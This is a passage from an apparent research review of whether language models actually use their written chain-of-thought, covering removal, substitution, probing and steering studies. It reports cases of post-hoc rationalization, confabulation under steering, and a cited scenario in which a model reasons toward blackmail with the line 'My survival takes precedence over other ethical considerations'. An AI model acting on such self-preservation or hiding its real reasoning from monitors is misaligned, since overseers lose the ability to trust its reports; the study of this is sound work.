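The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs. Suppose line eight of the tank solution checks the result. With the earlier lines intact, altering the check lowers the probability of "two hours" from 0.97 to 0.96. With the earlier lines altered, it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. These invented figures give a score of (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or 0.205. An experimenter who altered only the check would have seen only the 0.01 drop and might have called the check idle. In a post about the first version of the paper, Zhao, Sun and colleagues say such a step has an "or" role, because either the check or the earlier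 steps are enough for the answer. A step has an "and" role if the answer needs both that step and the earlier ones.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's and about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In the first version, 12% of the self-checking steps in one model and 21% in another scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues found high and low scores mixed throughout the text, whereas *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds idle steps after the point where the answer settles.

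These shares probably overstate how much of the text is idle, because the score measures only the effect a step would have if the model had to answer right after it. Suppose the first line of the tank solution gives the first pipe's rate as a sixth of the tank per hour. A model that had to answer at that point might have to guess the answer even if the rate was correct, just as it would if the rate was wrong. The line would then score close to zero, even though all the later arithmetic could depend on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as this flaw would lead us to expect, and they acknowledge that the method can miss some causal paths.

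Two further experiments suggest that the score still measures something real. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked again for the answer, accuracy stayed close to its original level, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. The higher-scoring half was therefore enough for a model reading it to answer, but this doesn't show that the model could have written those steps without the lower-scoring ones.

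In the other experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then took cases where a model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and added this difference to the activations at that step. On one set of competition problems, this steering made a Qwen model switch to a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. The model had apparently been disregarding a step that it could have used. When they steered in the opposite direction, to make models disregard a harmful step, random directions often worked too, in one case 76.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the computed direction.

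### Sentences the model would not have written

A model may ignore an altered sentence because it does not fit the rest of its reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from different models or from another run of the same model. For comparison, they let the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

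The sentences from elsewhere had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or expose anyone. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the behavior entirely. Barez and colleagues worried that unfamiliar text would exaggerate a step's importance, but here it made the reasoning seem less important than it was. The comparison is imperfect because two sentences that both express doubt can differ in how strongly they argue against blackmail.

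After an experimenter removes a sentence, the model may make the same point again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore generated new continuations until the idea stayed out of the text, and compared the outcomes with those of the original. By this stricter test, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as its motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

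### Repaired errors

A model may also give the same answer despite a planted mistake because it reasons well. Someone who finds "3 + 4 = 6" in their notes should correct it and carry on, and they will then reach the same answer as before even though they used their notes.

Models trained to reason at length often make such repairs. On *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a test of whether models correct errors, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.567. Adding the word "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.902, so it could already correct most of the errors but often did not attempt to. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), planted errors substantially lowered the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1. A substitution test that counts only changed answers would therefore make R1 appear to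 use its reasoning the least.

Models can also recover from an error in their reasoning without writing a correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four models. On school mathematics problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55–78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result but they then gave the right answer. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20 but the model correctly answered $18.

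The backup-route objection can explain why wrong text has no effect only if the model notices the error and discards the text. Phan and colleagues found some evidence of this. The models still recovered when the question was hidden and they had only the damaged reasoning, so they had not simply ignored the text and started again.

Without planted errors, the models almost never recovered in this way. At most 1.9% of their answers were right after reasoning that had gone wrong by itself. Phan and colleagues conclude that planted errors trigger a repair process that normal reasoning does not. A simpler explanation is that the models mostly make their own mistakes on problems that are too hard for them, where they have no other way to reach the right answer, while planted errors also appear in problems they can easily solve. A fairer comparison would match the problems for difficulty.

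Either way, an unchanged answer after a planted arithmetic error is weak evidence that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. Xin's box problems largely avoid this objection because the altered arrangement is a possible one, so a model could detect the change only by redoing all the earlier swaps. Models returned to the correct arrangement in at most 6% of runs.

The objection also matters for training. *CRoS* (2026) examines rewarding a model for changing its answer after someone damages its reasoning. Models rewarded for reacting to planted mistakes corrected themselves less and explored fewer alternatives. Rewards based on cutting the text produced shorter, less informative reasoning. Only 27–30% of those texts explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the paper's proposed alternative.

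### Measuring bypass inside the model

*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) applies the method from *Bypassing the Rationale* and reports a bypass score, equal to one minus the score in that paper. A bypass of 1 means that disturbing the activations of the written reasoning damaged the answer no more than disturbing other activations chosen at random.

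The paper's summary states that the researchers tried to penalize unfaithful reasoning and that answers were often still independent of the text. However, the paper describes only a prompt, and no training with a penalty. The prompt tells a model that an auditor will read its reasoning, and asks it to write down any thoughts about evaluation or manipulation. An automatic monitor rated the resulting reasoning as more manipulative, by 5.1 points on average on a 100-point scale, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked for such statements.

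The main bypass results come from a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. It used eight items: three in arithmetic, three in logic and two that ask which country Paris is the capital of. The researchers wrote the reasoning themselves and made it deliberately wrong in three items. Bypass was complete in four items, including both about Paris. It was lowest, at 0.44, in a logic item whose faulty reasoning makes Bob the oldest of three people. These scores are averages over the model's layers, so they can hide a strong effect in a few layers. One arithmetic item averaged 0.92, although some layers had no bypass.

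The researchers also found high bypass on StrategyQA, both in this model and in Microsoft's DialoGPT-large. They then replaced the activations with random noise on ten questions from TruthfulQA, and bypass was above 0.99 every time.

Another reason to doubt the eight-item results is that the model gave each reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, even though the reasoning had usually just stated that answer. The published prompts already end with the answer, so the experiment may have measured how likely the model was to write it a second time. At most, the results suggest that a very small model does not need a written explanation to connect Paris with France. They do not show what happens to reasoning after a penalty, because the model in the bypass experiment neither wrote the reasoning nor received a penalty.

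### Testing the tests

Researchers rarely know how a model reached its answer, so they cannot easily check whether these tests give the right result. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to have known faults. They started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and chose three kinds of puzzle that seem to require written reasoning: rearranging a string of ones and zeros, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15–18% of the puzzles without written reasoning and over 90% with it.

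| Type of reasoning | How they trained it | Test meant to detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fact | The prompt gives the right answer and asks for plausible reasoning | Removing the text | Detected |
| In code | Code words replace numbers and key terms, such as "sol-day" for Monday | Rewording the text | Detected, but the signal sometimes faded with more training |
| Internal | The model writes about an unrelated puzzle, then answers the original one | Replacing the text with irrelevant reasoning of equal length | Detected |

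Each test compares the log-probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For removal, the score is:

score = (log P(with text) − log P(without text)) / −(log P(with text) + log P(without text))

A score near zero means the model does not need the text, and a score near one means it does. Liu and colleagues compared each faulty model's scores with those of a model trained on ordinary reasoning.

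The formula can mislead when a model is nearly certain. In the earlier tank example, the probability of "B" was 0.97 with the text and 0.90 without it, which gives a score of 0.55. If removing the text had halved the probability from 0.50 to 0.25, the score would be only 0.33, although the text would have made a much larger difference to the probability.

The tests also worked less well on coded reasoning. Rewording it produced average scores between −0.020 and −0.048, on a scale from −1 to 1, and scores typically varied by more than that from one text to another. The rewording test can therefore detect a code across many texts but not reliably in a single one. Replacing coded reasoning with irrelevant text should have had about the same effect as replacing ordinary reasoning, because both contain information that the model needs. On the date puzzles, however, the result at the end of training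 still indicated internal reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might fix this. They also struggled to keep the coded and internal models accurate.

The success with after-the-fact reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt contained the right answer. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the model only had to copy the answer from the prompt. This does not show that the removal test can recognize a model that has settled on an answer by itself. Liu and colleagues also did not train a model that uses its text but could answer without it, which is the case the backup-route objection describes.

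## Answers that can be read from the model before it writes

If a model's answer to the tank problem is fixed as "B" before it writes its ten lines, its activations should contain that answer by then. Liu and colleagues' test of after-the-fact reasoning could not show whether this happens without help, because their prompt supplied the answer. Other researchers have looked for early answers in models that were not given one.

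### A probe at the colon

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested two models from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. All five were trained to follow instructions, but none was a reasoning model. They answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone
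- whether an action, such as "keeping things clean", is socially appropriate
- whether a sentence about sports, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up", is plausible
- whether a statement about the order of three objects fits a set of clues.

Every prompt ended with the words "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, just before the model began to write. They used 500 questions of each kind to build a probe and another 500 to test it. To build it, they averaged the activations on questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it went on to answer "no":

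direction = mean(activations before "yes") − mean(activations before "no")

score = cos(activations on a new question, direction)

The cosine measures how closely the new activations point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers summarized the probe's performance as an AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

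The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average. The last two columns come from removal and substitution tests on the same models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Gain in accuracy from writing (points) | Answers changed by an ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by a misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
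| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms and social judgments, the probe could predict nearly all of the model's answers, right or wrong, before the model wrote anything. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. It could not have scored that high if it had been detecting the correct answers instead of the model's own.

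The probe did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy most. Cox and colleagues conclude that on these questions the models work out the answer while they write. But larger gains from writing did not always go with worse probe results. Writing helped almost as much on sports, where the probe did much better. Within logical deduction, the probe did best on Gemma 2 9B, the model that gained most from writing. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 90%, and the probe's AUC was 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from writing, and the probe's AUC was only 0.688.

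### Easy to read and easy to overturn

For the removal test, the researchers took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with "...", and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of the smallest Qwen model's answers changed.

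For the substitution test, GPT-5 made small edits to each model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This avoids the problem raised in *The Last Word Often Wins*, that a model may copy an answer stated in the text. On anachronisms, the edited reasoning reversed more than half of each model's answers, and 78% in two of the models.

The models could nearly always spot an anachronism without writing, but often gave up a correct answer when the text argued against it. This combination fits the row "Not needed, but able to override" in the earlier table of four tests. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has it but can still abandon it. They did not run a rewording test or use filler of the same length as the original text, so the match is based on two of the four columns.

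Social judgments come closer to "Neither needed nor heeded". The probe predicted these answers just as well as those on anachronisms, but a misleading text overturned far fewer of them. An AUC of 0.99 therefore does not show how hard an answer is to change. The difference may be partly because a single false statement about when iPhones existed can settle an anachronism question, while a social judgment may leave more room to disagree with the misleading argument.

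The researchers also conclude from the ellipsis results that, for most models and tasks, the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. A removal test can't establish this, because of the backup-route objection. The results with misleading texts give some reason to think that the models normally do use their reasoning. If a false argument can overturn an answer, the model must be taking information from the text. It may do the same in a normal run, but there the text and the early answer agree, so nobody can see which one it used.

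On logical deduction, none of the 50 answers from Qwen 2.5 3B changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, although the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The model may have held the answer at the colon in a form that this simple probe could not detect, or it may have worked out the answer after the colon, when asked for one. The removal test shows that the model could answer without the written reasoning, but not that it had computed the answer beforehand.

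### The strength of the first preference

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly a model favors an answer before it reasons. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions directly, and recorded the probability of each option. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over *n* options:

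entropy = −(1 / log *n*) × the sum of P(option) × log P(option)

An even split gives an entropy of 1. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.12, which indicates a strong preference.

The researchers then separated two ways a preference could affect the final answer. It could shape the text the model writes, or it could change how much the model relies on that text afterwards. Both seemed to happen in their main example, Mistral-7B answering commonsense questions. When its preference was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, stated conclusions more openly and used fewer words to reject the other options. The text was also more likely to support the answer the model had favored at the start. When the preference was weak, the final answer depended more on how relevant and complete the reasoning was.

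These are correlations, and easy questions could produce both strong preferences and short explanations. Wan and colleagues came closer to an experiment by giving one model reasoning written by another, on questions where that reasoning contradicted the first model's own preference. When OLMo2-7B read Mistral-7B's reasoning on the common-sense questions, it followed that reasoning 78% of the time if its own preference was weak and 50% if it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83% and 51%.

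A strong preference made the models less responsive to contrary reasoning, but they still followed it about half the time. Differences in the strength of preference might also explain why Cox and colleagues' models gave way so much more on anachronisms than on social judgments. The AUC could not show such differences, because it depends only on how the questions are ranked. Wan and colleagues did not test any models trained to reason at length, which often reconsider an answer several times.

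### Steering toward the other answer

A readable answer might still have no influence on the model's final answer. To test this, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered its activations toward the opposite answer, along the direction their probe had found, at every position after the prompt. For comparison, they steered by the same amount in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

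The probe's direction changed more answers than the random directions did in every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. But the random directions often changed close to half of the answers too, which is the rate to expect if a large disturbance leaves a model guessing between "yes" and "no".

The steered models often wrote something false to support the new answer, which the researchers call confabulation. On one sports question, a model steered toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other models wrote something true and then contradicted it, which the researchers call non-entailment. One was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated this, and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

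They argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to choose a falsehood that fits the answer. But in a random sample of 200 steered texts that GPT-5-mini had classified, 108 were incoherent, meaning that they contained a false premise and also failed to support their conclusion. Another 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. The share of incoherent texts grew with the strength of the steering.

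It is also unclear how the steering changed the answers. The model that called Messi a basketball player may have been justifying a "yes" that the steering had already fixed. Or the steering may have produced the false statement, which then produced the "yes". The second possibility is serious because misleading text could overturn many answers without any steering.

Cox and colleagues use the non-entailments to argue that the written reasoning did not carry the change to the answer. In the limes example, the answer changed although the reasoning still supported the original one, so the text cannot have transmitted the change. But they acknowledge that they also steered the positions where the model wrote its final answer, which may have affected the choice between "yes" and "no" directly, without altering any earlier decision. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the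 final-answer phrase. Their steering also began only after the colon, so it never altered the early activations. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer when someone adds it later.

They repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task. Even on that task, steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions. The researchers suspect that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the text, since reinforcement learning rewards text that leads to right answers. Alternatively, their steering method may not suit this model.

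### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, obtained stronger results with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, a program they can run to do things like fetch the weather or control a speaker. Some requests needed one of the available tools, while others needed a direct answer, more information from the user or a tool that was not available.

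Probes could predict each model's decision before it wrote any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it recovered by the end. The early probes agreed with probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool. They report that this reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests. At the highest strengths, it reversed:

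| Model | Requests | Tool calls prevented (%) | Tool calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so disturbance alone does not explain these effects. But in four of the eight cells, most decisions did not change under the original steering.

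In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered toward calling a tool, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume but that the user must want it anyway, and set the volume to 100. In another example, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model searched for one immediately. When steered away from calling the tool, it wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether it needed to know the state, and ended with a request for more details.

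Esakkiraja and colleagues see such texts as rationalizations of a decision already made. Yet one of their comparisons suggests that the text may have helped produce the new decision. Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B responded without reasoning. On When2Call, it induced a tool call in 29% of cases, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. If steering had fixed the decision before the model reasoned, leaving out the reasoning should not have made such a difference. The comparison is confounded, however, because the researchers steered the model while it read the prompt and at every word it wrote, so longer responses received more steering.

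They did not steer GPT-OSS 20B, because its mixture-of-experts design, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, would have required another technique. This makes it harder to interpret Cox and colleagues' negative result with the same model. In this model too, probes could predict decisions about tools before it reasoned, so the low AUCs on three of Cox and colleagues' tasks may not apply to other kinds of decision.

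### Decodable is not the same as decided

An outcome can be predictable before anything has settled it. Someone who knows arithmetic can predict what a calculator will display, but the calculator still has to do the sum. A probe this simple cannot do much calculation of its own, so the information it detects must already be fairly explicit in the activations, but that information need not be a decision.

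An answer may be easy to predict because of a feature of the question. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) predicted whether four reasoning models would refuse a request. A probe on the first word of the reasoning had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, while a classifier that saw only that word's text did little better than chance. They caution that some requests may be so clearly harmful or harmless that the right response is obvious. The classifier also did not see the request, so it does not show how well the request's wording would predict refusal.

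In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared their probe with a classifier that reads only the input text, which Cox and colleagues did not do. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. During the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the text classifier's 0.631. The probe's score then rose to 0.976 at the end. When the model decided without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, against 0.621 for the text classifier. The early signal was therefore much stronger when the model did not reason.

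A probe may also detect a concept that the task depends on. Cox and colleagues looked for the words in the models' vocabularies closest to their probe's direction. For several models, the list for anachronisms included "impossible", along with many meaningless fragments. They think the models probably represent general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a specific answer to each question. In their view, such a concept may reasonably count as the early answer if it is enough to determine the final one. This argument is more convincing for yes-or-no questions than for problems like the two pipes. A model that recognizes that an iPhone does not belong at Iwo Jima has nearly answered the question, but one that recognizes that the pipes' rates must be added still has to calculate the answer of two hours.

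Even when a probe detects a preference for one answer, the model may later abandon it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to identify which answer Qwen3-8B favored just before it stated one. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the second model answered "walk". It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text. Six runs are very few, and the second model's accuracy depended on how it was questioned. While Qwen3-8B was stating an answer, the second model identified that answer in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open question.

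Another problem with probing during the reasoning is that a probe may detect the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates. They probed the model just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the upcoming name in 96.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% by chance. Another identified the final answer in only 22.1%, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance.

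In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the activations just before one name with those from just before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

The opposite pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with lettered options. The final answer was much easier to read than the next letter the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and type of probe all at once, so they cannot tell which change reversed the pattern. Cox and colleagues' probe is less exposed to this problem because it works at the colon, where the next word normally starts an explanation.

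*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for commitment. Researchers should also check which answer the model would give if it had to answer at that moment, and whether that answer stays the same through the rest of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues' ellipsis test covers the first requirement, and on anachronisms their models kept at least 86% of their answers. The misleading texts show that some continuations would change the answers, though most answers may stay the same when a model writes its own reasoning.

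### When the experiment changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that changing a model's reasoning can also change how the model uses it, a problem that affects all of these interventions. They had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in writing and changed a number in one step. What the model wrote next followed the changed number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy a finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

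The usual conclusion would be that the model had often worked out the sum without its text. Kang and colleagues considered another possibility, that the model normally uses the text but relies on it less when it detects an error. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns during normal additions and imposed them on the model as it read an altered step. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from every earlier one.

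When the researchers imposed the normal attention patterns, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it was free to adjust its attention at the same step. As a control, they imposed patterns recorded from other altered additions, and the model followed the altered number 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself make the model follow the wrong number. When free to adjust, the model seems to have shifted its attention away from the error.

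Like Phan and colleagues' results with planted errors, this suggests that a substitution test can understate how much a model normally relies on its reasoning. Misleading text already overturned most answers on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, so the models' normal reliance on their reasoning could be even greater there. The 73.3% is not a direct measure of normal reliance either, because imposing a fixed attention pattern may also prevent the model from checking its work, which could be part of how it ordinarily adds.

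Steering can cause the opposite error. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues showing that changing activations can switch on a normally dormant pathway. A direction could then change the answer under steering without having contributed to it in an ordinary run. One way to reduce this risk would be to alter the activations only at the colon, and by no more than they naturally vary between questions. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues did this.

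## Answers that settle partway through the reasoning

On logical deduction questions, Cox and colleagues' models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. When a model does this, the answer must settle at some point in the text. The steps before that point may have produced the answer, while later steps may have no effect on it.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Daniel Scalena, Sara Candussio and colleagues looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer settles, and named it the commitment boundary. They call the steps after it "epiphenomenal" because those steps barely change the probability of the final answer.

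### Finding the boundary

Like Lanham and colleagues, the researchers cut a model's reasoning before the first sentence and after every sentence, and force an answer each time. They add the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the answer and the model's confidence in it, measured by the probability of the answer's first token. The boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

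rise at sentence *i* = confidence after *i* sentences − confidence after *i* − 1 sentences

A model that must answer will always produce something, so the researchers also need a threshold for deciding whether it has a real preference. They set it separately for each run, halfway between the confidence without any reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

threshold = confidence with no text + ½ × (confidence with full text − confidence with no text)

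Below the threshold, the model has "no guess". Above it, the model has a "final guess" if its current answer matches its final answer, and a "mid-guess" if not.

Suppose a weaker model than the one in the earlier examples attempts the tank problem. With no text it picks "C" with a confidence of 0.30, and after all ten lines it picks "B" with 0.98. The threshold is 0.30 + ½ × 0.68, or 0.64. The other figures are also invented:

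| Lines kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.30 | No guess |
| 1 | C | 0.32 | No guess |
| 2 | C | 0.70 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | B | 0.42 | No guess |
| 4 | B | 0.95 | Final guess |
| 10 | B | 0.98 | Final guess |

After line two, which deals with the three-hour pipe, the model briefly favors three hours. Its confidence in the right answer rises most, by 0.53, with the addition in line four, so that line is the boundary. The model can give the right answer from that point, although it does not write "two hours" until line seven, and the last six lines hardly affect its confidence.

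Scalena and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, using questions from competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled in one step rather than gradually. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, depending on the question set. In Gemma's reasoning it came only 13–23% of the way through, so Gemma wrote as much as 87% of its reasoning after its answer had settled.

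Almost all the forced answers after the boundary matched the final answer. The largest rise in confidence could still have been in an intermediate guess, because the recorded confidence is for whichever answer the model gives at that moment.

The text before the boundary appears to be real reasoning. On MATH-500, about two in five GPT-OSS 20B runs contained at least one mid-guess, which the model later gave up. Runs with more mid-guesses were longer, with a median length of 428 tokens for none, 609 for one and 904 for two or more. Separate runs on the same problem tended to produce the same mid-guesses, which suggests they were tempting wrong answers rather than noise from the forced answering.

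### Changing the numbers

Cutting the text at the boundary shows that the earlier part is enough to produce the answer. To test whether the later part can still affect it, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. With 20% of the numbers changed, 61% of answers survived changes before the boundary and 95% survived changes after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

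The two conditions keep different amounts of text, which exaggerates the contrast. The researchers cut everything after the boundary when they damaged the part before it, leaving the model only the damaged text. When they damaged the part after the boundary, they left the earlier part intact. Even a model that relied equally on both parts would probably do better in the second condition. A fairer comparison would keep the full text in both conditions and change the same number of figures in each.

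The 28% of answers that changed in the second condition also pose a problem for the claim that the later text does not affect the answer. One likely explanation is that the last part of the reasoning usually states the answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers, so the experimenters may often have altered the stated answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model may simply copy a stated answer. Scalena and colleagues do not separate changes to the stated answer from changes to the checks around it.

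Either way, the result fits the row "Not needed, but able to override" in the table of four tests, and leaves open whether the model uses the later text in an ordinary run. Phan and colleagues found that a model can repair small errors, so the 95% survival rate doesn't prove that the text is unused either.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a more selective test, which replaced the text only at steps written after an internal signal for the right answer had stopped changing. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, while replacing other steps lowered it more. This is better evidence that many late steps contribute nothing, although accuracy would not reflect a change from one wrong answer to another.

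### Which runs count, and what a forced answer measures

Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which the model was wrong without any reasoning and became much more confident of the right answer by the end. The model in the earlier sections, which gave "B" a probability of 0.90 before any reasoning, would have been excluded. The results therefore omit the easiest questions, where the reasoning might have no effect on the answer. They also omit runs that end in a wrong answer, which may develop differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start, and that a reasoning model more often reached one gradually than suddenly.

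The researchers also dropped runs in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one (for example, 420 and 49 both begin with "4"). This removed 57% of Gemma's 90 runs on AIME 2025, so its result there is based on about 39.

Forcing a model to answer is an intervention, because the model might otherwise have kept reasoning, and models respond to it differently. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when reasoning ends very early, some models continue it in the answer section, while GPT-OSS 20B gives only an answer. Scalena and colleagues limit this by dictating the start of the final sentence, but they still measure the answer a model would give when forced. They also warn against concluding that the text after the boundary is useless, since it might serve purposes other than producing the answer.

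The boundary is also visible only in hindsight. Every election count has a moment after which the lead never changes hands again. Anyone can find that moment once the count is over, but this does not mean that the ballots still uncounted at that point could not have changed the result.

### Recall questions and science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when answers settle in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. All their questions had four options. At each step of the reasoning, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice:

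- a probe that combines activations from many word positions
- a forced answer
- a monitor, here the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text so far and named the answer it was heading for, or said that there was no sign yet.

They call reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer reveals the final choice well before a reader of the text could tell.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall. One was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 began to reason. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe started much lower and improved gradually, as did the monitor.

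Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning, and took the difference between the two rates. A difference near zero means that both rose at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two kinds of question was much weaker.

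Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions to output "N/A" rather than guess too early, which made it lag more. The probe may also be a weakness, because the researchers trained it on recall questions and then used it on science questions without retraining. But forced answers don't require a probe, and for R1 they gave almost the same contrast, 0.505 against 0.010.

Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on R1's output, but only on the recall questions. In general, the larger the model, the earlier a probe could predict its answer. Whether a question is easy therefore depends on the model, and the same ten lines on the tank problem could be performative in a large model but necessary in a small one.

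### Stopping early

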